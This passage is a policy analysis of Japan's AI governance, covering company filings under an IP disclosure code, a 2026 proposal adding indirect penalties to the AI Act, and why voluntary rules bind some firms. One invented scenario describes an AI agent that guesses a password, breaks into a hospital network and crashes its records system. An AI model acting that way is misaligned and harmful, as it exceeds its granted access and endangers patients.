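| Principle 1: general disclosure | Covers the listed items; publishes a list of crawlers; lets website owners keep their content out of training | Accepts |
| Principle 2: requests from rights holders | Declines | Will say whether its data or their sources include the address |
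| Principle 3: requests from users | Declines | Will say the same about the address of similar content |
| Reasons or limits | Models don't store addresses; no reliable way to answer; risk to trade secrets and security | Answers as far as it judges reasonable, given the records it has kept |
| How to ask about an address | No procedure | Web form, with a published policy on scope and timing |

Google gave three reasons for declining. The first was that a model is not a database and does not contain the original data or web addresses. That is correct, but Principle 2 is about the training data, and a company could answer from its records of what it collected.

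Google's second reason was that it has no mechanism for reliably telling outsiders whether it used a particular address. This is close to saying that it has no system yet, which the code accepts only if the company says when it will have one. As 春夏冬 points out, Google gave no date. Google could argue that such a system is technically impossible, which the code would accept as an explanation. SB Intuitions has promised to answer the same type of question, which makes that argument harder to believe but does not disprove it, because Google may have far more data to search.

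The code accepts the third reason, the risk of exposing trade secrets and security information. But the draft expects companies to consider a request sincerely and discuss it first, even when they think a trade secret is involved. Google has ruled out all such requests in advance.

ABEJA also declined both principles, saying it does not hold the addresses from which its training datasets were crawled. This reason is easier to defend, since the code covers only information that a company can easily check. ABEJA added that some of its datasets are public and that anyone can search them. The illustrator might learn more by searching those datasets herself than from a company's yes or no, but she would learn nothing about the rest.

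Some of the measures described in the filings predate the code. Google introduced Google-Extended, the control that lets website owners keep their content out of training, in 2023. SB Intuitions' policy on handling requests is better evidence that the code changed something, because it covers a kind of request that the code created. However, the policy is only a commitment until the company answers such a request.

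### What the public list reveals

The Business Guidelines also call for companies to report how they follow the principles, but there is no common place to publish these reports, so a company can decline without drawing attention. With the list, readers can see what each company declined and compare the reasons. For example, they can compare Google's filing with SB Intuitions' and ask why one company can offer what the other cannot.

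A simple count of participants would be misleading. Google, ABEJA and SB Intuitions each count as one filing, but two of these companies declined two of the code's three principles. In an anonymous survey, all three companies could truthfully have said that they had accepted the code.

Business customers may use the list more than the public does. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe, in a seminar paper for the law firm Miyake, advised companies that they could not ignore the code even though it has no penalties, because markets and trading partners could see how they had responded. One respondent to the consultation hoped that companies would consult the disclosures when choosing an AI supplier. If they do, a supplier that files a vague disclosure could lose sales.

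However, the list does not show which companies the code covers. A reader can't tell whether a missing company has refused, is still preparing its filing or falls under an exception, and nobody can calculate what share of the covered companies has filed. The secretariat could fix much of this by naming the largest generative AI services in Japan and marking those that have not filed.

Outsiders can test some of the promises. If an SB Intuitions model generated an image resembling a picture on someone's website, the user could send the company a Principle 3 request and publish how long it took to reply. The secretariat could collect this evidence more systematically by asking companies to report in their annual updates how many requests they received, answered and refused.

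## The 2026 proposal for legal duties and penalties

In November 2026 the government outlined an amendment to the AI Act that would require providers of the most capable AI to guard against a few extreme risks, report serious incidents and obey government orders. Those that refused would face penalties. Under the disclosure code on intellectual property, by contrast, a company can decline the principles if it explains why.

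### Thirty days from first meeting to outline

Officials were considering fines before the working group on the legal framework first met. On 22 October 2026, ministers and outside experts held the first meeting of a council on AI and digital reform. iNews24's *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (2026), a South Korean report based on the newspaper Yomiuri, described plans to study fines for companies that neglect to prevent cyberattacks or ignore government inquiries and orders. The same council also wanted to let AI do more of the work that the law reserves for lawyers and tax accountants.

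The working group met six days later. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The other six members are two academics, two practising lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. None represents consumers, whereas the group that prepared the AI Act had a member from a consumer association.

At that first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that it was no longer enough to argue whether to tighten or loosen regulation. The news site 日本時事新聞, which quotes the group's papers and minutes, reports that several members wanted a narrow law. One thought that AI legislation should not address every risk involving AI. Another warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law covered them.

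Prime Minister Takaichi told a French-hosted conference on AI security on 9 November that Japan would review the Act. Two days later, the secretariat showed the group a draft and six companies gave their views. The group held its third meeting on 18 November entirely in writing, with the secretariat circulating an outline of the group's conclusions. Shiozaki spoke at another meeting on 27 November, the day the outline of the bill came out, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*.

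The work on the 2026 outline took thirty days. The study group behind the 2025 Act held seven meetings from July 2024 and took public comments. It also held hearings with 15 researchers, businesses and others, according to the advisory bodies' summary of their interim report. The government thus spent far longer preparing a law without penalties than outlining one with them. The Diet can still examine the bill at length, but the 2026 group had little time to settle the hardest details and left most of them open.

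### Which AI moves to hard law

The secretariat's draft of 11 November divided the problem into four combinations of AI capability and type of harm. The group saw a strong need for hard law in only one of them. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI above a set level of capability** | New legal duties. Example: a leading model gives a user a working plan to attack a power grid | Existing laws and guidelines. Example: the same model ranks older job applicants lower |
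| **All other AI** | Existing laws and guidelines. Example: a small, old model helps someone to write a simple virus | Existing laws and guidelines. Example: a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy |

In the outline of 18 November, the group narrowed the specified risks to cases in which AI seriously disrupts society. This could happen if someone misuses AI for a cyberattack or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or if AI behaves unexpectedly. The group rejected a single law for all AI risks. It also considered it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting both.

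So the bill would change nothing for most people who deal with AI at work. Age discrimination is not a specified risk, so the 58-year-old applicant whom Hoshikawa's hiring tool ranked 212th would have the same rights as before, even if the tool ran on the world's most capable model.

The draft also separated companies that provide AI as a service from people who use it. The group gave priority to providers because no industry law governs them, while criminal law and industry rules already cover much of what users do. The law would cover a provider if its AI could play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan used the service to a certain extent. The group would consider exempting specialised services whose design makes them low-risk.

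Many companies build products on someone else's AI model. The group thought that in these cases the model's provider should take the safety measures, and that the government should be cautious about putting the same duties on companies that merely build in AI already made safe under the law. This is sensible, since a small software firm can't retrain a model it rents, but it depends on the provider being subject to the law. If the model's developer is unknown or out of the law's reach, someone else has to take the measures.

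### Duties, orders and indirect penalties

The proposal became more detailed over the month. The first two columns of the table are based on 日本時事新聞. The last column combines a Kyodo report, as relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), with Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026), from the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan.

| | Draft of 11 November | Outline of 18 November | Outline of 27 November, as reported |
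|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Duty to take measures against specified risks | Same duty | Make AI refuse to explain cyberattacks or how to make biological weapons; stop it from breaking into other companies' servers |
| Reports | Companies report to the state | Companies report serious harm; the state can also demand reports | Companies report serious incidents |
| State powers | Recommendation; order if necessary | Recommendation and order | Recommendation, then order; on-site inspections (Faisal) |
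| Penalties | For disobeying an order | For breaching a reporting duty or an order | For disobeying an order; also for false reports (Faisal) |
| J-AISI | Role open for discussion | Larger role, without details | Technical assessments (Faisal) |

The working group calls the proposed penalties "indirect" because the state could punish a company only for failing to respond properly when officials asked for a report or told it to act. A direct penalty would punish a company for what it did, or failed to do, in developing or using AI. A provider with poor safeguards would breach a legal duty, but the state could not punish it for that breach alone.

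The group's 18 November outline left some doubt about when a company could be penalised. According to 日本時事新聞, one passage mentioned penalties for companies that do not follow a recommendation, but the list of items for the law mentioned only reporting duties and orders. Kyodo and Faisal both say that a company that ignores a recommendation would receive an order before any penalty, which is probably what the government intends.

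A serious drawback of indirect penalties is that they do not punish a provider's first failure. A provider that wants to save money on testing can wait until officials notice a problem and then comply with the recommendation. The argument for indirect penalties is that nobody yet knows which safeguards work for models that change every few months. A direct penalty would require lawmakers to define in advance what a company should have done, and a careful company could still be punished for guessing wrong. At the first meeting, members had raised both direct penalties and emergency orders as options where public safety was at stake. The group decided against direct penalties, and neither Kyodo's account nor Faisal's mentions emergency orders.

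### One incident, step by step

Suppose Hoshikawa also places temporary nurses. It uses an AI agent to check hospitals' shift rosters. The agent comes from Tarnbrook, an invented American developer with millions of users in Japan, and its model is capable enough for the law to apply. One night the agent cannot open a roster. It guesses an administrator's password, gets into the hospital's network and changes settings until the patient records system fails. The hospital turns ambulances away for two days. Under the proposal, the case could go like this:

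1. **Report.** Tarnbrook tells the government what happened, because its service has caused serious harm.
2. **Questions.** Officials demand the agent's logs and any earlier tests for this kind of behaviour. If Tarnbrook refuses, it already risks a penalty.
3. **Assessment.** J-AISI examines whether the safeguards were good enough.
4. **Recommendation.** The government recommends that Tarnbrook stop its agents from using passwords that customers did not supply. If Tarnbrook makes the change, the case ends there and it pays no penalty.
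5. **Order.** If Tarnbrook does nothing, the government orders the change.
6. **Penalty.** If Tarnbrook disobeys the order, it can be punished.

Under the current Act, officials could ask the questions in step 2 and give the advice in step 4, but Tarnbrook could ignore both. The proposal would probably make the most practical difference in step 2, because officials who have the logs can warn other hospitals within days, whatever happens to Tarnbrook later.

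The procedure would not help the hospital or its patients, who would have to seek compensation under existing law. Hoshikawa only used the agent, so the bill's penalties would not apply to it, though the hospital might sue it for negligence. If the agents kept breaking into networks while officials worked through steps 3 to 5, the government would need a faster way to stop them.

How the incident unfolds also depends on Tarnbrook's honesty at the start. Outsiders would notice a hospital turning ambulances away, but not an agent that copied files from a server and left. The government would learn of the copying only if the company reported it, which is a reason to punish false reports and failures to report more heavily than slow compliance.

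### How large the penalties would be

Faisal reports that a company could pay up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, for disobeying an order, and that individuals could go to prison for up to a year. No official source has confirmed either figure. Jiji Press gives no amounts in its report on the outline, and neither does IT之家 in its summary of Kyodo's report. The group's outline of 18 November specified neither the type of penalty nor a maximum. A prison term would also be harsher than the fines Yomiuri described in October. Both figures are best treated as provisional until the government publishes a bill.

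If the reported figure is correct, the fine is small by international standards. According to the working group's papers, the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million for providers of general-purpose models, and laws in California and other American states allow civil penalties of up to $1 million. For a company with annual sales of $10 billion, a 3% fine would be $300 million, nearly 480 times the reported Japanese maximum.

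A fine of 100 million yen would hardly deter such a company from skipping a safeguard that cost more. Other consequences could have more effect. Faisal reports that the government could publicly name companies that fail to follow recommendations or orders, a formal mechanism that the current Act lacks. A prison term would put pressure on individual managers, at least those who live in Japan or want to travel there.

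### J-AISI's proposed role

The proposal would give J-AISI, which now writes guides, a role in enforcement. According to Faisal, it would evaluate how capable an AI system is and whether its safeguards are adequate. The capability evaluation could determine which companies the law covers, and the safeguard evaluation could determine whether they receive a recommendation.

The institute is not ready for either. In its November outline, the working group described J-AISI as already carrying out safety evaluations of AI models, but in April the Cabinet Office had concluded that the institute lacked the resources to evaluate AI. A Cabinet Office paper on revising the AI Basic Plan shows that government panels had been discussing how to strengthen it since 18 February, before officials needed an enforcer. The institute had about 30 staff in March, and it would have to contradict companies with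 thousands of engineers about their own products. If it cannot do that, the government will have to rely on the companies' own tests, and its power to issue orders will be less effective.

J-AISI has cooperation agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that Jiji Press thinks the government had in mind. Company engineers may speak less freely to the institute if its findings can lead to an order. The government could reduce this risk by separating the staff who do joint research from those who assess safeguards, but that would be difficult with so few people.

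### What the companies wanted

Six companies spoke at the hearing on 11 November, but the Cabinet Office did not publish OpenAI's paper, so the public cannot compare OpenAI's position with those of its closest competitors.

Anthropic went furthest in favour of regulation. It told the group that voluntary efforts by AI developers were "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models. It said that reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months would be suitable legal duties. It also wanted countries to accept one evaluation and one report for each model, and asked Japan to count a Hiroshima report towards any legal reporting duty.

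Anthropic deserves some credit for asking to be regulated, but it also has an interest in the outcome. It already has to deal with Californian and European rules, so a compatible Japanese law might add little to its compliance costs while binding competitors that do less. Its last request is also generous to companies, because the OECD does not verify Hiroshima reports. Its main claim could still be right, and the working group had its own evidence for it, since some companies had not cooperated with a government inquiry.

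Google advised against a "rigid approach" and opposed duties that apply before a company releases its AI. If Japan did require incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to cover only incidents that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to all providers, whatever their size or country of origin and whether or not they release their models' weights.

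Limiting reports to actual damage would spare officials many trivial notices but leave them waiting for harm to occur, as Article 16 does. The group found a reasonable compromise in which companies would have to report on their own initiative only when serious harm occurred, but the state could also demand information when such harm was likely.

SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, was mainly worried about fairness between Japanese and foreign companies. It argued that if the law did not apply to services run from abroad, the burden would fall on providers that take precautions in Japan. It also asked the government to limit reports to what was necessary and to protect trade secrets.

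The group's outline a week later matched many of these requests. It called for harmony with foreign rules, care with trade secrets, no duplicate paperwork and coverage of foreign services. The companies more likely influenced how the duties would work than whether there would be any, because the secretariat had drafted the four core powers and duties before the hearing. Members had also already asked on 28 October how the law could reach foreign providers.

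### Does the bill admit that soft law failed?

The bill can be read as a sign that Japan tried soft law and it failed, and the history gives this reading some support. The cabinet left reporting duties out of the 2025 Act, and in November 2025 the Cabinet Office was still presenting the Act as the basis for a legal system that would be a model for the world. A year and a half after the Diet passed the Act, similar duties appeared in the outline. The group also proposed penalties for the kind of refusal that officials had met under the Act.

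The other reading is that the government is completing a design that always allowed for further legal measures. The Act has a review clause, and in February 2025 the advisory bodies recommended continuing work on the legal framework after the Act to deal with future risks. The indirect penalties also resemble the fines for uncooperative companies in METI's agile governance reports.

Technology had also changed since legislators passed the Act in May 2025, when they could not have assessed models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The government had such models in mind when it stressed the growing risk of cyberattacks in its draft of the second AI Basic Plan, published in June 2026, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

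The review clause, however, is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is broad enough to cover almost any change, including repeal. It explains why an amendment fits the Act, but not why the government wanted this one. The content of the proposal is a better guide to that. If new risks had been the only reason, the government could have added a duty to take safeguards and left it without penalties, like the other duties in the Act. Instead it proposed to punish companies that don't answer or obey. The penalties are a response to the weakness of voluntary cooperation, and in this respect the government did concede a failure.

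The concession is narrow, because the group kept guidelines and existing statutes for three of its four combinations of AI and risk. It did not examine whether the Business Guidelines had made ordinary companies more careful, so the bill is not evidence of whether the guidelines worked. The government also continued to remove obstacles to AI. *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 5 December that the government planned to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules to make AI easier to use.

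### What the government has yet to decide

The most important gap is that Japan's working group has not said how capable a model must be before the duties apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, and the American state laws start at 10²⁶. A computing threshold is easy to apply because developers know how much computing they used. But one view at the first meeting was that the computing needed would fall over time, so the law should also take into account what models can do. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, it could fall below a fixed threshold.

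Testing for capability avoids this problem, but a company might not know whether the law covers it until someone has tested its model. The government could decide which models to test based on the amount of computing involved, then use the results to decide which providers have duties, though this would again depend on J-AISI.

It must also decide how many users in Japan are enough for the duties to apply. The group considered use in Japan because companies should be able to recognise their own duties, and a company can count its users. But user numbers are a poor measure of danger, because an attacker needs only one account, and a criminal abroad can attack a Japanese hospital with a model that nobody in Japan uses.

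The proposal's focus on services leaves two further gaps. First, an open-weight model can run without a provider. Second, the proposal does not clearly cover developers that are still experimenting with a powerful model or using it only internally, because they may not be providing a service to anyone.

Enforcing the law abroad may be the hardest problem. The group wrote that the law should "naturally" cover, to a certain extent, foreign services used in Japan, and Faisal names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek as companies it could reach. OpenAI and Anthropic were represented at the hearing by their Japanese operations, so officials have someone in the country to deal with. But inspecting a Tokyo sales office might reveal nothing about how engineers in California trained a model. A company with no office or assets in Japan could ignore a fine, and the government has not said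 whether it would then try to block the service.

As of mid-November 2026, the government planned to publish its full reform plan by the end of the year, according to another IT之家 summary of a Kyodo report, *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026). Faisal expects the bill to reach the Diet in its 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in January.

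## Why voluntary rules have bound some companies and not others

Companies have mostly followed Japan's voluntary AI rules when compliance meant doing something easy and public, such as writing an internal policy, completing a questionnaire or joining a government list. They have been slower to help people who might sue them, and some have refused to answer officials at all. The table compares the cases.

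| Instrument | Target | Participation | Verification | Highest level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Guidelines | Every business that develops, provides or uses AI | 46% of respondents from industry associations had used them | None | Practice, by companies' own account |
| Appropriateness Guidelines | Everyone who develops or uses AI | No count | None | None |
| Hiroshima code | Developers of advanced AI | 35 reports under version 2.0, 8 of them Japanese | OECD checks that answers are complete, not that they are true | Practice, by companies' own account |
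| J-AISI's guides and tools | Companies that develop or provide AI | Eleven named companies joined the task force on the tool | None | Practice, in trials |
| Request over Sora 2 | OpenAI | Deleted videos on request, according to a minister | Rights holders can see whether a video is gone | Practice, cause uncertain |
| Request over Grok | X | No reply by 16 January 2026 | Outsiders can test the product | Practice, but the change came before Japan's public warning |
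| Article 16 inquiries | Any business | Some companies did not cooperate | Officials cannot inspect | None |
| Disclosure code on intellectual property | Generative AI offered to the public in Japan | Five filings by 27 October 2026 | Officials check that a statement exists | Adoption |

None of the cases includes a measured change in outcomes. The internal affairs ministry's surveys do not cover the Appropriateness Guidelines, which appeared the month after the latest survey ended.

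### Administrative guidance and reputation

Japanese ministries have long relied on non-binding requests, known as administrative guidance. The International Bar Association's *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI* places the AI Act in this tradition of often favoring "regulation by guidance" over punishment.

*Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) makes the fullest case that Japan's soft-law tradition works for AI. Kyoko Yoshinaga, who studies technology law and policy at Keio University, argues that Japanese companies tend to follow a guideline because they know they could otherwise lose government support, damage their reputation or provoke stricter regulation. Ministries also invite leading companies onto the commissions that write the rules, which implicitly commits those companies to the result. She adds that companies fear reputational damage far more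 than legal penalties, because they cannot survive without public trust.

Yoshinaga helped the economy ministry draft its AI guidelines for business, according to Transformer's October 2025 article *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy*. She therefore knows the process well but also has some stake in the guidelines' success, and her commentary contains no figures on how many companies comply. She acknowledges that the model "rests on the premise of trust and voluntary compliance", and that the government may need stronger rules if companies don't behave responsibly. She wrote this two months before a minister announced that X had not responded over Grok.

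The first round of Hiroshima reports supports Yoshinaga's point about close ties between companies and ministries, since Japanese companies filed more of them than companies from any other country. But ministries probably invite companies that already take AI governance seriously, so these companies may have been committed to it before they joined a commission. Yoshinaga also writes that many technology companies were already following the three older sets of guidance that the Business Guidelines replaced. If so, Japanese companies do follow non-binding rules, but those companies had less to change when the 2024 guidelines came out.

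Even a well-connected company may decline rules it finds inconvenient. The AI company ABEJA had a seat on the panel that approved the disclosure code on intellectual property, and it has another on the working group that reviewed the AI Act. These ties may explain why it filed under the code on the first day, but it still declined two principles, citing a practical obstacle. Another Japanese company, SB Intuitions, accepted both, which shows that a shared business culture doesn't lead every Japanese company to the same answer. Five filings are too few to establish a broader pattern.

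Reputational pressure works only when outsiders can see what a company is doing. Transformer gives the example of a student who created an AI application that supposedly identified autism from photos, and who had to withdraw it in 2024 after a public backlash. The application's claims were public, whereas nobody outside Hoshikawa, the invented staffing company, can see how its recruiters use their hiring tool. Reputational pressure should therefore be strong for products that the public uses and weak for software that companies use internally, including software that decides who gets an interview.

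Companies can also protect their reputation without changing much. The University of Tokyo's handbook on the Hiroshima process describes a published transparency report as partly insurance against problems and partly a management tool. A company that wants insurance has reason to publish a reassuring report, whereas a useful one would also include the company's weaknesses. Some companies complied with Japan's corporate governance code only formally, and the same could happen with transparency reports.

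The government has made little use of the pressure it does have. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, says officials may publish the name of a company that breaches its obligations under the AI Act when they consider it necessary, but the law firm Oh-Ebashi found no formal mechanism for doing so. The working group did not name the companies that had failed to cooperate, so their reputations did not suffer.

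Some commentators attribute the success of soft law to trust. Transformer groups Japan with other "high-trust societies" such as Singapore. However, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* lists low trust in authorities as one of three possible reasons for the Japanese public's pessimism about AI. The two views are compatible if companies follow ministries because they depend on them for subsidies, contracts and permits, whether or not they trust them. Dependence also explains the uneven results better than trust does, because some companies depend on ministries far more than others.

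### Small firms, and the difference between trying AI and reorganising around it

Most of what Yoshinaga describes applies to companies that ministries know. A ten-person firm with a customer-service chatbot has no seat on a commission and is too little known to attract press criticism. It may be willing to follow the guidelines but have nobody to do the work. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* warned that start-ups often lack the resources for safety and governance. It proposed that the government make responsible use less burdensome, for example by clarifying how existing laws apply and explaining how to evaluate AI safety.

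A 2026 review in *Risk Sciences* by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo helps explain why willingness is not enough. The journal's publisher, KeAi, summarises it in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*. The review starts with the problem Japan's government was trying to solve. The population is ageing, and farms, care homes, building sites, shops and logistics companies are short of workers. Many companies also run old IT systems whose maintenance engineers will soon retire. The government therefore worried more about the consequences of not using AI than about the risks of using it.

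In the team's cross-national surveys, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on objective tests of AI knowledge but had the least confidence in their own understanding. Wang and Yokoyama conclude that people hold back mainly because they lack trust in AI, not because they refuse to accept it. They agree with Yoshinaga that voluntary guidelines can act as real constraints in Japan, and they give similar reasons: administrative guidance, companies' concern for compliance and reputation, and close coordination between ministries and organised business.

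Their results for the period since the Diet passed the AI Act are mixed:

- Personal use of generative AI rose sharply.
- Trial use within companies came close to international levels.
- The gap between large companies and small and medium-sized ones in actual deployment did not narrow.
- Companies' ratings of their own digital transformation stayed near the bottom of the scale.

Wang and Yokoyama distinguish trying AI, as when an employee asks a chatbot to summarise a meeting, from integrating it into an organisation, as when a company replaces its old order system and reorganises three departments around the new one. Integration takes capital, technical staff and a manager with the authority to change how people work. As Wang puts it, "promotional instruments lower the cost of trying," but they don't supply the capital, staff or authority, and small firms lack all three. The government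 seems to have reached the same view, because it shifted the goal of its second AI Basic Plan towards changing how organisations work and make decisions.

The rise in use is weak evidence for the AI Act, since AI models also improved a lot over the same months and people would have used them more anyway. The gap between large and small firms is more informative. If the price of the tools had been the main obstacle, cheap chatbots should have helped small firms catch up.

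The same distinction between trying AI and integrating it applies to safety, though KeAi's summary doesn't mention this. Writing an AI policy is like trying AI, and Hoshikawa's legal manager can do it in a week with a free template. A quarterly test for age bias is closer to integration, because it needs someone who can analyse the data and a manager who can switch off the tool while forty vacancies are waiting to be filled. The Business Guidelines usefully set out what a small firm should do, but they don't provide the staff or the authority to do it. This would explain why surveys find that many more companies adopt policies than put them into practice, even among those that mean well.

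Wang and Yokoyama also warn that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare, high-impact events. One reason is that public pressure usually follows a visible failure, and a catastrophe may have no smaller failure before it. Another is that a single provider without precautions may be enough to allow one. Suppose twenty providers have equal market shares and nineteen take voluntary precautions. Those precautions would protect 95% of job applicants from biased hiring software, but they might be almost useless against an attacker who wants a model's help building weapons, because the attacker can go to the twentieth provider.

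They also warn that a law written to promote AI may make it harder to add regulation later. The panel's outline of a bill with penalties appeared less than six weeks after KeAi published its summary, which suggests that the obstacle is smaller than they feared, though the Diet has not passed anything yet. They see the yearly revision of the AI Basic Plan, which survived a change of prime minister, as a way to adjust policy without amending the law.

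### Foreign developers

Yoshinaga thinks that soft law can reach foreign companies because those that ignore guidelines could face restrictions on their operations or tighter oversight. The AI Act contains no power to restrict a service, so this threat depends on other statutes or on laws the Diet might pass later. A Transformer article suggests that social pressure could make companies comply instead, since a company like OpenAI needs goodwill to profit from the Japanese market. But the same article quotes Kenji Kushida of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, as saying that building on global platforms "seems inevitable" for Japan, which would make it hard for the country to threaten to do without them.

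OpenAI and X are both American and neither faced a Japanese fine, but they responded differently. OpenAI deleted videos when asked, signed an agreement with J-AISI and spoke at the working group's hearing. X had not replied by the time the minister made the matter public. This may be because OpenAI wants Japanese businesses as customers, and they can buy from a competitor, while X relies on users, most of whom stayed.

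But the requests also differed. OpenAI deleted individual videos, which it had other reasons to do, whereas the government asked X how it would stop its chatbot from producing a whole category of images. OpenAI was also not on the first list of companies that accepted the disclosure code, so its interest in the Japanese market has not led it to accept every voluntary rule. The two cases are consistent with foreign companies cooperating where they have business to lose, but the simpler explanation that companies agree to easy requests fits them equally well.

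### How guidelines gain legal force indirectly

Courts can give weight to a guideline even if no official can enforce it. The clearest official support for this is METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), which a study group of legal and technical experts prepared. Under Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code, someone who negligently infringes another person's rights must pay for the damage. Negligence means failing in a duty to avoid damage that one could have foreseen.

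According to METI, a company that analysed its risks along the lines of the Business Guidelines can use that work as evidence that it could not have foreseen damage from an unusual risk. METI also treats reasonable measures against the risks the company did expect as evidence that it met its duty to avoid harm. Checking that a supplier is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, may also count as evidence. METI stresses that neither following nor ignoring the guidelines automatically decides a case.

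METI had reason to spell this out, having told the study group in August 2025 that companies might not follow the guidelines because their link to liability was unclear. The Japan Association of New Economy later asked for reduced liability for companies that follow the guidelines. METI's guidance gives those companies a weaker benefit, an argument they can make in court.

The argument would work differently depending on who makes the final decision. METI distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one. With assistive AI, a court would ask whether the person took proper care, much as it would if no AI were involved. METI cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed a car navigation system down a narrow, overgrown road and scratched the car. The Fukushima District Court held that the driver should have relied on their own judgement, and did not hold the manufacturers liable.

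When AI replaces human judgement, there may be no individual decision to examine, so METI draws on cases about cash machines. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that a bank can avoid a finding of negligence over an unauthorised withdrawal only if it managed the whole system to prevent such withdrawals as far as possible. By analogy, a company would have to show that it set up and ran its AI system with care, that it needed to leave the decision to AI, and that the AI was accurate and safe enough, normally at least as good as a reasonable person doing the same work.

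Suppose the 58-year-old applicant sues Hoshikawa. If the company argues that its tool only assisted the recruiters, the court could ask whether a recruiter took proper care, which is hard to claim for someone who never opened her file. If it argues that the tool replaced the recruiters, it would need evidence that the tool ranks applicants at least as well as a careful person. Hoshikawa would have that evidence only if it had tested the tool, as the guidelines recommend. The applicant would still have to prove that she suffered damage and that Hoshikawa's negligence caused it.

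In its August 2025 slides, METI listed logs and risk assessments among the important evidence in such disputes, and noted that courts might order companies to produce some documents. Good records are the best defence for a company that has been careful, but they can also be used to show that a company was careless. A company that suspects its tool is biased may therefore prefer not to test it.

Nobody knows yet how much weight judges will give the Business Guidelines. METI bases its general approach on decisions that concern older technology and predate the guidelines. When it published the guidance, METI said there were too few precedents on AI. It also cautions that courts may not adopt its views. According to the minutes of the study group's first meeting, members questioned a plan to call the result "rules" (準則), partly because courts have the last word on what the law means. The guidelines'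 indirect force therefore rests on official opinion, which judges have apparently yet to confirm.

METI's guidance also does not analyse cases in which the developer, the provider and the business user are three separate companies, or cases that involve open-source AI, though both are common. In Japan, product liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, covers only physical goods, so it applies to a robot but not to hiring software on its own. On 24 November 2026 another government panel began to discuss liability and compensation for harm from AI, with its report due in June 2027 at the earliest. *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026), a Jiji Press report, gives the example of an AI agent that buys something its user didn't want. Under current law it is unclear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible.

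Fear of liability under METI's new guidance cannot explain the uptake recorded in the internal affairs ministry's two surveys, because they date from 2024 and 2025 and METI published the guidance in April 2026. Advisers have since begun to tell companies about it. In a legal newsletter of July 2026, PwC (2026) told companies considering AI agents that they should know the guidance, and explained how AI governance could lower their risk of having to pay damages. In its next survey, the internal affairs ministry could ask companies whether they adopted the guidelines to reduce that risk.

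Directors' duties could have a similar effect. Japanese company law requires directors to manage with due care, so if a board ignored well-known official guidance and the company suffered a large loss, shareholders might argue that the board had breached this duty. METI's study group dealt mainly with harm to third parties, so its guidance doesn't settle whether that argument would succeed.

Contracts can turn a voluntary guideline into an obligation. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives an example from farming, where the agriculture ministry has non-binding guidelines on contracts for AI and farm data. When a farmer buys smart equipment with a government subsidy, the contract with the system's supplier must comply with those guidelines, and the supplier is then bound by the contract. Baker McKenzie notes that some scholars call this "semi-hard law".

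Government purchasing may do the same for AI in general. In May 2025 the Digital Agency issued a guideline on how ministries should buy and use generative AI. Yoshinaga writes that it applies the principles of the Business Guidelines throughout procurement and contracting. Purchasing requirements could influence companies that administrative guidance does not. A foreign developer that doesn't care about a ministry's opinion may still want its business, and a small supplier may find the money for testing if a contract depends on it.

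There is little evidence so far that companies use contracts this way among themselves. In the internal affairs ministry's 2024 survey, only one respondent had cited the Business Guidelines in an agreement with an outside party. The survey took place seven months before the procurement guideline, so the figure may have risen. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (2026) recommends that Japan add standardised reporting, certification and "incentive-based enforcement" to its cooperative model. Ministries already control some incentives, namely subsidies and public contracts.

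### Separating Japan's influence from other rules

Even when a company in Japan clearly changes its practice, the cause may be foreign law or the company's own policy rather than Japan's voluntary rules. Large Japanese companies sell in Europe, so they have to prepare for the EU AI Act. Developers of the most capable models also face American state laws, such as California's, which covers catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. Many of these developers also have their own safety policies.

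Researchers disagree about how far European rules spread. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides. One side argues that companies can split their compliance by market. They build a model once, which is the expensive part, then give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. The other side argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each country would cost too much, so the European standard becomes the global one.

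Both arguments may be right about different practices, which matters for judging Japan's rules. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about biological weapons, people in Japan benefit whatever their government does, so Japan can claim little credit. Documentation, complaint procedures and product settings, however, can differ by country. X's limits on Grok, for example, depended on whether an image was illegal where the user was. A change in these practices that appears only in Japan is therefore more likely to have a Japanese cause.

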